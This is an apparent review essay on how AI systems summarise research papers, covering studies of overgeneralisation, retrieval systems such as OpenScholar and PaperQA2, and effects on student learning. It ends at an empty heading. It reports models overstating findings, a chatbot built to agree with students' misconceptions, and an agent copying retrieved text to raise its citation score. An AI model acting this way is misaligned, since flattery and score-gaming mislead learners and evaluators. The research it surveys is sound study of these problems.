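
In one original study, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in this group. Its sentence omits the dose, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index.

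Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. With a simple request for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries had one, so its rate of overgeneralisation was 45% (65 − 20 out of 100). The table gives this rate for the newer models, tested in March 2025, under three prompts: the simple request, an instruction to work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

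| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |

The paper's headline range of 26–73% comes from the first three models. These rates understate how often the models broadened a restricted conclusion, because only 80 of the abstracts had one. With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened 71 of those 80, or 89%. The newer models summarised only medical abstracts, and results may differ in other fields. In the multidisciplinary journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts already had a generalised conclusion, which left few for the models to broaden.

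Claude did best in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. They found no significant difference between the abstracts and the summaries by any of the three Claude models, and they recommend Claude for summarising research. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did overgeneralise, though much less often than LLaMA 3.3 70B or ChatGPT-4o. Its summary was broader than the abstract in 22 cases and narrower in only 2. If the model had no tendency either way, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

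The researchers conclude that newer models tend to be worse. LLaMA's rate rose from 31% for LLaMA 2 to 69% for LLaMA 3.3. OpenAI's rose from 14% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 45% for ChatGPT-4o, but fell to 21% for ChatGPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test.

For the full articles, the researchers also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarise research for clinicians. They compared these with 600 summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, using an odds ratio:

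$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p_m/(1-p_m)}{p_h/(1-p_h)}$$

Here $p_m$ is the share of model summaries with a generalised conclusion and $p_h$ is the share of human ones. The odds ratio was 4.85, with a 95% interval of 3.06 to 7.70. The paper describes this as model summaries being nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations, but an odds ratio above 1 is larger than the ratio of the percentages. If 20% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 55% of the model summaries did, which is less than three times as many.

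The average also combines very different results from individual models. The paper's regression results correspond to odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. This comparison did not include Claude.

None of the analyses adjust for summary length. One broad sentence is enough to class a summary as generalised, so a model that writes more sentences has more chances to include one.

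Summarising also differs from answering a question. A question such as "By how much did scores rise in this study?" leaves little room for a broad claim. A generic question such as "Does spaced practice work?" encourages a generic answer, perhaps more strongly than a request for a summary does. The experiment shows that models can broaden a finding even when they have the text, but its percentages do not apply to question-answering systems.

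### Why asking for accuracy may backfire

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's rate rose from 26% to 67%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its rate fell from 11% to 4%.

Peters and Chin-Yee compare this with an effect in human psychology, in which trying not to think of something makes people think of it more, but they did not test that explanation. A simpler possibility is that the models treated "inaccuracies" as meaning only wrong facts. The prompt did not mention tense or sample, and a summary can keep every number right and still change "was" to "is".

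The researchers suggest two reasons why models overgeneralise. Models learn from scientific and popular texts that are full of generics, and the people who rate answers during training may prefer those that are confident and widely applicable. The experiment examined only the finished summaries, so it does not directly support either explanation.

### What counts as an error in a summary?

In the newsletter post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the experiment counts every broader wording as an error, whether or not the broader claim is reasonable. Abstracts are short and cautious by design, while readers expect a summary to explain what the findings mean. Researchers routinely interpret their results more broadly in a paper's discussion section than in its abstract. On this view, the models may have been writing a different kind of text from an abstract.

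Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this. They did not judge whether any generalisation was justified, and they acknowledge that generics can make science more accessible to the public, who want to know what a result means for them. They note that *NEJM Journal Watch* is written by experts for experts, and that a university press office might exaggerate more than it does. But they argue that someone who asks for a summary of a particular text should get the claims in that text.

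The objection is weaker for the full articles. The baseline for these included the discussion section, and the odds of a generalised conclusion were still 6.7 times as high in the model summaries as in the articles.

Discussion sections may also be more cautious than Grawitch assumes. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used the open model GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly each section of about 14,000 papers from eight journals stated the main result. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, the claims were weakest on average in the discussion. No person checked the ratings, and they measured the strength of claims rather than their breadth. If the pattern is real, a system that stores only abstracts could reproduce them faithfully and still sound more certain than the full papers.

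*ReLay* (2026) cites research that found plain-language summaries written by models to be no worse than human-written ones, and occasionally better, on readability, informativeness and adherence to guidelines. None of these criteria directly measures whether a summary keeps the limits of a finding. A summary can state those limits in simple language, as in "In this study, spaced practice helped undergraduates for a week, but not for a month."

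Some of the summaries also overstated the original findings. In one abstract, researchers reported that a procedure to restore blood flow to a limb was safe and could be performed successfully in certain patients. According to DeepSeek's summary, the study "concluded" that the procedure is "a safe and effective treatment option" for these patients. A student who repeated this would credit the researchers with a stronger conclusion than they wrote.

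Grawitch is right that the experiment does not show how many summaries would mislead a reader. Utrecht University's press release about the experiment, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, overstates the evidence by calling up to 73% of the conclusions "inaccurate". That figure counts broader conclusions, some of which may be true.

### How people and models interpret generics

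Whether broader wording misleads readers depends partly on how they interpret it. In their follow-up, Peters and colleagues showed 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. They also collected 50 sets of responses from each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Nearly all the laypeople had a bachelor's degree, about as much education as many students who use these tools.

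Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated from 1 to 5 how credible it was and how widely it applied, from only the people studied to all people. The table shows how ratings of the generics differed from laypeople's.

| Group | How widely the claim applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
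| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist may therefore mean a generic claim more narrowly than a student reads it. The models rated the same claims as even broader, which the researchers suggest could help explain why models use so many generics in summaries.

The participants' preferred wordings complicate that explanation. When asked how to report a significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of those who expressed a preference chose "this study suggests", and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 26 of 50 responses, partly because it would be easiest for non-experts to interpret. DeepSeek-V3.1 had rated generics as the most widely applicable but chose one in only 2 of 50 responses, so a model's rating of generics does not reliably predict whether it will choose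 one.

The follow-up also raises a problem for the original experiment. On average, participants rated past-tense claims 0.36 points lower than generics on how widely they applied, but tense affected psychologists much more than laypeople. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) found no difference between generic and past-tense headlines, although readers took headlines with the word "some" slightly more narrowly.

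Yet the original experiment's main measure depends heavily on tense. The paper breaks down the changes by type for the four older models, and in all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. The 2025 experiment therefore largely measured a change that lay readers may barely notice. Naming the sample probably protects a student better than using the past tense, since "spaced practice raised scores" and "spaced practice raises scores" both leave out who took part.

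### Models from 2026

No published study appears to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's coding with models released in 2026. In an informal test, Grawitch tried their three prompts on a single text, the Peters and Chin-Yee paper itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear.

The closest larger study measures certainty instead of scope. Changing "may help undergraduates" to "helps undergraduates" makes a claim more certain without extending it to anyone else. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*. GPT-5.4 mini judged which version of each finding expressed more certainty. Its judgements matched the average judgement of 129 people moderately well, and better than a typical individual's did.

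| Model | Certainty rose | Certainty fell |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 understated findings twice as often as it overstated them, so not all newer models tend to overstate findings. The task also encouraged a journalistic style, which a student's question about a paper would not.

In a test closer to how people use these systems for study, five smaller models rewrote or summarised 500 abstracts. Depending on the model, 11% to 23% of the claims were stated with more certainty than in the original, and the models raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. An automatic judge rated these changes, but people had not validated it for texts of this length.

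On the news task, instructions to the model helped instead of making the problem worse. Belem and colleagues told five models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. The share of findings whose certainty changed fell from 64% to 42%, and increases in certainty no longer clearly outnumbered decreases. Unlike "do not introduce any inaccuracies", the last instruction explicitly mentions certainty.

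The two studies also had conflicting results on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a generalised conclusion at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and recommend low settings. In Belem's study, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 made changes in certainty more common for every model, and most of the additional changes were increases. The studies used different models and measured different things, so a low temperature may reduce overgeneralisation but make overstated certainty more common.

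## Which system designs reduce the errors, and what do they cost?

A basic RAG system searches once, writes once and never checks its answer. Developers have tried to improve on this by ranking passages more carefully, having the model criticise its own draft, letting it search again or decline to answer, and replacing the written answer with quotations. Most of these additions make the system slower or more expensive, and some also reduce the number of correct answers the student gets.

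### OpenScholar

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in February 2026) combines several of these additions in one free system for questions about the research literature. The system searches 45 million open-access papers, split into about 234 million passages of 250 words.

For each question, OpenScholar retrieves the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It adds papers from a keyword search of Semantic Scholar, a free index of research, and from a web search limited to academic sites. A reranker then orders the candidates, and the system keeps the best ten, with at most three from any one paper. A language model uses these passages to draft an answer with citations, then writes up to three comments on the draft. If a comment identifies missing content, the model also writes a new search query. It revises the draft one comment at a time,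 then checks that the claims have adequate citations and adds more from the retrieved passages where needed. The researchers do not describe this last step as deleting claims that no passage supports.

One version of OpenScholar uses GPT-4o. Another uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that the researchers trained on the system's own output.

To test the system, Asai's group built ScholarQABench, a set of 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Because 2,759 of them have no reference answer, the researchers could score only the citations in the responses to those questions. Citation F1 combines citation precision and citation recall. The main comparison of correctness uses just 100 computer science questions, each with a list of points that a good answer should contain. An OpenAI model scored the answers, and 40% of the score depended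 on general qualities such as length and citations, which put models without sources at a disadvantage.

| System | Correctness | Citation F1 | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 45.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 cents |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 52.4 | 31.1 | 1 cent |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 | 5 cents |
| OpenScholar with the small model | 51.1 | 47.9 | 0.3 cents |
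| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 | 30–230 cents |

Nature Asia's press release *Computer science* (2026) reports that OpenScholar led GPT-4o by 6.1% and PaperQA2, which can search repeatedly, by 5.5%. These figures are the differences in points between the small model's score and theirs, although the 2024 abstract gives 5% and 7%. PaperQA2 was just as good at citations, and may have been disadvantaged because the researchers could not give it papers behind paywalls.

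OpenScholar with GPT-4o scored 12.7 points higher than GPT-4o alone. Giving GPT-4o the passages accounts for 7.4 of those points. The rest of the design added the other 5.3 and made each question five times as expensive to answer.

The study's best-known figure is that GPT-4o invented 78–90% of its citations. In that test, GPT-4o answered from memory, without retrieval, and listed paper titles, and the researchers checked whether the papers existed. In computer science, an average of 4.52 of the 5.74 references per answer did not exist (78.7%). In biomedicine, the average was 4.97 of 5.24 (94.8%), which is above the published range. OpenScholar invented none, as expected, since it ties its citations to retrieved passages. The comparison shows the benefit of retrieval over memory, but not that OpenScholar cites better than GPT-4o with a search tool.

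Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) called OpenScholar "hallucination-free", but this means only that it cited no nonexistent papers. Its citation F1 was between 40 and 48, so many claims still had missing or inadequate citations.

### What each part of OpenScholar contributes

Asai and colleagues removed one part at a time and repeated the test on the computer science questions.

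| Part removed | Small model: correctness | Small model: citation F1 | GPT-4o: correctness | GPT-4o: citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 47.9 | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Reranking | 49.6 | 28.2 | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| Self-criticism | 51.1 | 50.2 | 55.1 | 31.0 |
| Citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 30.6 |
| Special training | 49.4 | 42.3 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Reranking had by far the largest effect on citations. Self-criticism helped GPT-4o, but the small model's citations were slightly better without it. Revision can also make an answer worse. When the researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to produce training examples, the first draft was rated better than the final version in about 20% of automatic comparisons, because of over-editing or repetition. The differences of about two points in correctness could be due to chance, since there were only 100 questions.

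Sixteen experts compared AI answers to 108 questions with answers that had taken other experts about an hour each to write. They preferred OpenScholar's answer to the expert-written one 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it used the small model. They preferred the answer from GPT-4o without retrieval 32% of the time.

The system's answers were also longer, averaging 706 and 1,447 words for the two versions against 424 for the experts, according to Times Higher Education. To see whether length explained the preference, Asai's group had GPT-4o shorten 50 answers to about 333 words. The experts still preferred the shortened answers or called a tie in 75% of cases, close to the 77% for the full answers.

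The experts' preferences are weak evidence about unsupported claims, though. They spent an average of five minutes on each comparison, while experts in Elsevier's study needed seven minutes to check a single claim. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% mentioned coverage and only 9% mentioned citations. The experts therefore mostly rewarded OpenScholar for its broader coverage.

### Exact extracts instead of written answers

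A system can avoid invented sentences altogether by answering only with exact extracts from its sources. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for questions about more than 114,000 papers on language technology. The paper's title calls this "hallucination-free question answering".

The system retrieves passages in the usual way and gives each one, with the question, to a model with only 150 million parameters. The model estimates the probability that each token in the passage is part of the evidence. The system then shows the stretches where this probability is high enough, joining any that are at most 20 characters apart. Because it copies text from the passages and generates none, it cannot make up a number or change "may help" to "helps".

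However, the program copies the stored text, which may differ from the PDF. If extraction software misread a digit, the extract will contain the wrong digit. Converting these papers also replaced figures and some formulas with placeholders, so the system cannot quote them.

An exact extract can also mislead in other ways, as in these invented answers to the question "Does the benefit of spaced practice last?"

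| Invented answer | Nonexistent paper? | Invented text? | Misleading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The gain lasted a month", citing the real paper | No | Yes | Yes |
| The sentence reporting the 6-point gain, without the next one about the month | No | No | Yes |
| A sentence from the introduction about lasting benefits in earlier studies | No | No | Yes |

All three answers would pass the test that produced OpenScholar's figure of zero. The last two would also be free of hallucination as Recski and colleagues define it, because every word in them comes from the paper.

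The researchers tested the extraction step on 20 questions with five passages each. They marked the relevant words by hand, and 53 of the 100 passages had none. Precision here is the share of extracted words that they had marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the system extracted.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-Verbatim's small model | 65% | 45% | 54% |
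| GLM-5 | 45% | 54% | 49% |
| Mistral Small, asked for longer extracts | 34% | 73% | 47% |

About a third of the text the best extractor returned was irrelevant, and it missed more than half of the relevant words. It was better than Mistral at withholding extracts, returning none for 60 passages, compared with 35 for Mistral.

One question, which a language model wrote from a 1991 paper, called for the three conditions under which an algorithm treats two sequences as equivalent. The search returned passages from four other papers instead. One passage was a 4,700-character description of an algorithm, in which the researchers marked only one 92-character sentence as relevant. That sentence mentions merging equivalent states but does not list the conditions, so a student could receive an exact quotation of it and still not have the answer.

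These results are preliminary, because the researchers marked the passages themselves and did not measure how well they agreed with each other. The method needs little computation, about half a second per passage on an ordinary processor. But the student has to connect the extracts and work out what they mean, and the test included no students.

### Agents that search repeatedly

*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes PaperQA2, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse in which a language model chooses which tool to use next. It can search for papers by keyword, follow citations to related papers, gather evidence or write an answer. To gather evidence, PaperQA2 ranks the passages by their embeddings, and a language model then summarises each of the top 30 and scores its relevance. If the evidence seems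 insufficient, PaperQA2 can change the keywords and search again.

A version of PaperQA2 with a fixed sequence of steps was significantly less accurate. PaperQA2 could search again but rarely did. Its most accurate runs averaged 1.26 searches per question, so most questions took only one. Accuracy also depended on the quality of the summaries, which raised it when GPT-4 Turbo wrote them and lowered it when GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 70B did.

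Skarlinski and colleagues also used PaperQA2 to write encyclopedia articles about human genes. Experts checked a sample of statements from these and the matching Wikipedia articles without knowing which was which. Of PaperQA2's statements, 13.5% had a citation that did not support them, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. Each PaperQA2 article took about eight minutes and cost $4.48.

Its successor, PaperQA3, reads figures and tables as well as text. *Introducing PaperQA3* (White, Braza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how much one component contributes to AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures. According to the announcement, the original paper shows only in a figure that removing this component made little difference. PaperQA3 looks at a figure only when the model requests it, because irrelevant figures can confuse the model. The system also checks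 whether a paper has been retracted.

White and colleagues report that their system raised accuracy by 15 to 45% over PaperQA2 on parts of the LABBench2 test. They work for Edison Scientific, which sells the system and built the test. Laurent and colleagues, mostly from the same company, found that search tools helped general models a great deal with questions about a paper's main text. The models still did much worse when the answer was in supplementary files, which may be spreadsheets, PDFs or images.

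Repeated search need not be expensive. The research institute Ai2 reports in *Now in Nature* (2026) that it has extended its work on OpenScholar with DR Tulu, a small agent that searches in several steps. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, first trained the open model Qwen3-8B to imitate searches by GPT-5, then had it answer thousands of questions and rewarded good answers. A second model wrote the marking criteria and kept revising them to catch new faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to get a better citation score.

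The table shows scores on ScholarQA-CS2, the later version of the computer science test.

| System | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with a single search | 40.4 | Not given |
| Qwen3-8B with DR Tulu's search tools | 57.2 | Not given |
| The same, after imitating GPT-5 | 72.3 | Not given |
| DR Tulu, fully trained | 88.3 | 0.19 cents |
| OpenAI's research agent | 79.6 | 180 cents |
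| Ai2's ScholarQA with Claude Sonnet | 87.7 | Not given |

Training improved the score by 31 points without any change in the tools. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) also reports that agents trained to search 16 million biomedical abstracts did better than untrained retrieval systems. But ScholarQA, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, came within a point of DR Tulu, so a system can do well on this test without choosing its own steps.

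DR Tulu's lead over OpenAI's agent may be partly due to the scoring. DR Tulu attaches the supporting excerpt to each citation, while commercial systems typically give only a link, which earns at most partial credit on this test. The excerpts are still useful to students, who can check them more quickly than a whole web page.

More searching does not always help. *SciRAG* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks a question into smaller ones and searches for each. It also follows citations between papers, whereas GraphRAG follows links between concepts. On yes/no questions about biomedical research, the *SciRAG* system's accuracy rose from 76.2% with no extra rounds of searching to 84.1% with two, then fell with three or four. The researchers suspect that irrelevant material overwhelmed the model.

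SciRAG with GPT-4o also scored 69.0 for correctness on OpenScholar's 100 computer science questions, 11 points more than OpenScholar with GPT-4o. Its citation F1 was lower (34.0 against 39.5), which Ding and colleagues attribute partly to SciRAG's tendency to add summaries and inferences without a citation. SciRAG cost 16 cents per question. Ding and colleagues put OpenScholar's cost at 12 cents, more than twice the figure its developers reported.

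Even good agents miss most of the literature on a topic. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven research agents, OpenAI's o3, found only 21% of the papers that experts had cited in their own surveys. Three newer agents reached at most 25%, mainly by listing more papers, a larger share of which were irrelevant. Reading in stages may reduce the time and text that agents use. In *DeepXiv-SDK* (2026), agents that looked at a paper's outline before opening individual sections used less of both than agents that read whole papers, and gave better answers to 47 questions.

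### Declining to answer

The simplest way to let a system abstain is to tell it that it may. PaperQA2's main test, LitQA2, has 248 multiple-choice questions about details that appear in biology papers but not in their abstracts, and each question includes an option for not having enough information. Skarlinski and colleagues gave the same questions to nine people who had a doctorate in biology or a related field or were studying for one. They had about a week and full internet access, and were paid for each correct answer. The table converts the study's accuracy and precision into results per 100 questions.

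| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperQA2 | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| People | 68 | 24 | 8 |

PaperQA2 was right about as often as the people it was compared with but wrong only half as often, because it declined to answer more questions. The "superhuman" in the study's title refers to this higher precision, with 85% of PaperQA2's attempted answers correct against 74% of the people's.

Whether extra refusals are worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. With do Rosario's penalty of $k$ for each wrong answer, a stricter rule that prevents $w$ wrong answers but loses $r$ right ones is an improvement if

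$$k\,w>r$$

PaperQA2 had 12 fewer wrong answers than the people and 2 fewer right ones, so its caution is worthwhile if $k$ is greater than 2/12, or about 0.17. Almost any student would accept that trade. A rule that prevented 10 wrong answers but lost 30 right ones would be worthwhile only if $k$ were above 3. In Mala's study, one small model almost never hallucinated with the weaker retriever, because it declined nearly every question.

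Developers can adjust how strict a system is by requiring a minimum relevance score for passages, as Dayarathne's group did, or by having a second model judge whether the passages are sufficient, as Joren's group did. They could also use a classifier like the one in *PaperAsk* to withhold doubtful answers. The amount of text the system is given also matters, but its effect is hard to predict. PaperQA2 had its highest precision when it wrote from 15 summaries and its highest accuracy with 5. The researchers' explanation is that more text helps a system find the answer but also distracts it, but that would predict the opposite result.

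Some of PaperQA2's refusals may have been correct, since the researchers intended some questions to be unanswerable, but the overall figures do not separate correct refusals from needless ones. PaperQA3's reported gains are in accuracy, which counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so they do not show whether it is better at declining the right questions.

### Checking the finished answer

Another option is to write the answer first and then compare each claim with its source. OpenScholar's citation check is a limited version of this. Without it, citation F1 fell by 4 points for the small model and 9 points for GPT-4o. The same model writes the answer and checks it, so it may repeat its own misreading of a passage.

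A separate checker also makes mistakes. In Sinha's test, GPT-4o mini caught 67% of hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 7% of faithful ones. Suppose a checker did equally well on single claims, and 10 of every 100 claims were unsupported. If the system deleted every flagged claim, this would be the result:

| | Before the check | Deleted | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
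| Supported claims | 90 | 6.3 | 83.7 |

Deleting doubtful claims would reduce the share of unsupported claims from 10% to about 4%, but nearly half of the deleted claims would be supported. One of them might be the one-month result the student needed. Marking doubtful claims instead would keep that result, but the student would have to check about 13 claims, roughly half of them needlessly.

Claims without a citation need checking as well. Ding and colleagues took the uncited sentences from 100 of SciRAG's answers and had three language models compare them with the retrieved text. The models judged 5.3% to 6.6% of these sentences unsupported. They could agree this closely and all be wrong, because model judges can share a tendency to accept weak support, and no person checked their judgments. The figure also excludes cited sentences, which can be wrong too.

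Page-level citations still leave readers to check the claims themselves, but make checking faster. PaperQA3 now shows the page numbers and figures behind its citations, although White and colleagues do not report whether this reduces errors or helps readers find them. The page number is most reliable when the program copies it from the stored passage, as in De Faveri's system. A language model that writes the number itself can get it wrong, as the one in the NASA study did.

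## Do students notice the errors, and what happens to their learning?

A page number in an answer helps only students who check that page. In the most direct experiment on whether learners catch a chatbot's errors, they had about a 15% chance of reporting one, and those who encountered errors did far worse on the practice problems. Even accurate answers can harm learning, because students who read them instead of the paper do less of the thinking. Yet several trials have found that AI help improves learning, including one in which human tutors supervised every message.

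### Planted errors in a statistics lesson

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics participants were learning. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems in a setting similar to an online course. They could use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked, and they also had an online textbook and search engines. Every chatbot response had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage reports.

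In Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), participants had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors averaged 25–30% on the practice problems, compared with 60–66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors. Undetected errors also lowered participants' belief in their own ability.

The 15% figure is based on reports, so some participants may have noticed an error without pressing the button. But the fall in accuracy suggests that most did not notice, since few people would knowingly apply a false rule to the next problem.

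In surveys and interviews, participants explained why they had not checked the answers. Some looked up an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This does not work for beginners, who may know nothing about the topic or have it wrong. The doctoral students who accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking them had the same difficulty. Other participants trusted the chatbot's answers over their own knowledge because it sounded fluent and confident. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported errors more often.

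The errors affected some people more than others. Non-native speakers of English and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. Women and people who knew less about statistics had larger drops in their practice scores. The university's account does not explain the difference between women and men.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) also found that trust made people who were looking up information with a chatbot less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot's first answer was wrong. In these cases, each extra unit of trust multiplied a participant's odds of ending up with the right answer by 0.69 ($e^{-0.37}$), while each extra unit of chatbot literacy multiplied them by 1.51 ($e^{0.41}$). For someone with a 30% chance of getting the answer right, one more unit of trust would lower that chance to 23%, and one more unit of literacy would raise it to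 39%. Giving the chatbot a warmer manner had no clear effect on accuracy in these cases.

Because Li and colleagues planted the errors, their experiment measures what an error does once it appears, not how often errors appear. They call the setting quasi-experimental, which usually means that participants were not assigned to groups purely at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The participants studied basic statistics and read no research papers. An error about a paper might be easier to catch, because the student has the paper, or harder, because the only evidence against it may be a single table row.

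### Shorter answers and expressed uncertainty

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, tested two changes that might help learners notice errors. One chatbot gave shorter answers, and another expressed uncertainty in every answer.

Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not lead them to use other resources more. This only partly solves the problem for questions about papers. A careful reader can see that a result from undergraduates does not prove that spaced practice helps ten-year-olds, but cannot tell from the answer alone that it gives 84 participants for a study that had 48.

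Learners adopted fewer incorrect responses from the chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but its effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that such warnings need to be more credible and that learners need a way to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

A warning on every answer cannot show a student which answers are wrong. Suppose a share $e$ of answers are wrong, and the system attaches a warning to a share $a$ of the wrong answers and a share $b$ of the right ones. Then:

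$$P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{warning})=\frac{e\,a}{e\,a+(1-e)\,b}$$

If 10% of answers are wrong and all answers carry a warning, then $a=b=1$ and an answer with a warning still has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the system instead warns about 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the chance is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.09), or 44%. A warning would then give the student a good reason to open the paper, but the system would need to distinguish its weak answers from its strong ones.

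### Chatbots that agree with a student's mistake

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested its effects on 24 students who were new to machine learning. Each student tried to improve two programs that trained a model badly. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each, such as leaving extreme values in the data.

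The students used a different chatbot for each program, both based on GPT-4.1. Another language model inferred what each student had misunderstood and passed this to the chatbot. One chatbot then endorsed the misunderstanding, and the other corrected it.

With the sycophantic chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time following unhelpful advice and improved the program significantly less. They did not rate it less helpful or reliable, and 71% described no difference between the two chatbots.

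The design made the contrast between the chatbots stronger than it would be in ordinary use. The model that inferred the misconceptions could see the solutions, so the corrective chatbot had better information than most chatbots do. The sycophantic chatbot was built to agree, and the experiment does not show how often ordinary products behave that way. But students can invite agreement through their wording. A student who asks "So the benefit of spaced practice lasted a month, right?" reveals the answer they expect. A more neutral question would be "What were the scores after a month?" Bo and colleagues did not test whether neutral wording helps.

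### Learning less from an accurate answer

Summaries can reduce learning even when they contain no errors. Melumad and Yun's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People used either a language model or web search to research an everyday topic, then wrote advice about it for someone else. Those who used a language model reported shallower knowledge and felt less invested in their advice. Their advice was also sparser and less original, and recipients were less likely to adopt it.

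*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how researchers separated the effect of the format from the effect of the facts. In the first experiment, 1,104 people used ChatGPT or Google to find out how to plant a vegetable garden, so the two groups may have read different information. In the second, 1,979 people could enter only one query, and everyone received the same facts, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third experiment compared Google's web links with its AI summaries, so both groups used the same company's product. The summaries still led to shallower learning.

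Links to sources did not solve the problem. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*, in Science News Explores, describes an experiment with about 800 people in which ChatGPT supplied links, and only about one in four opened any. The article also says that people who used ChatGPT were less likely to adopt their own advice, but the paper's abstract shows that this finding is about the people who received the advice.

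The experiments relied on participants' own reports, human ratings and automatic comparisons of the texts, and did not test how much people remembered. The participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so they had less reason to read carefully than a student with an exam. Looking up gardening tips is also very different from reading a research paper, though a paper probably gives the reader more to work out.

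*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) had earlier found a similar trade-off in a setting closer to academic work. Students who used language models for scientific inquiry put in less mental effort than those who used search engines, but their inquiry had less depth.

AI help can also leave people less able to work alone. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people answered eight reading-comprehension problems with texts from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test. One group of 104 could use GPT-5 for the first five problems but not the last three, while another group of 97 had no help. The researchers present the experiment as further support for the finding in their title, which they had first tested with fractions.

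How AI tools affect comprehension may depend on how well someone already reads. *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages* reports that the tools improved comprehension among weaker readers and worsened it among stronger ones. Weaker readers gained most from a Socratic chatbot, which teaches by asking questions, while stronger readers lost most with a tool that summarised the text. Giving a whole class the same summaries could therefore help some students and leave others with a poorer understanding than if they had read the paper alone.

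A chatbot that never made a mistake would prevent the losses in the statistics experiment, but not those that come from skipping the reading.

### When AI help improves learning

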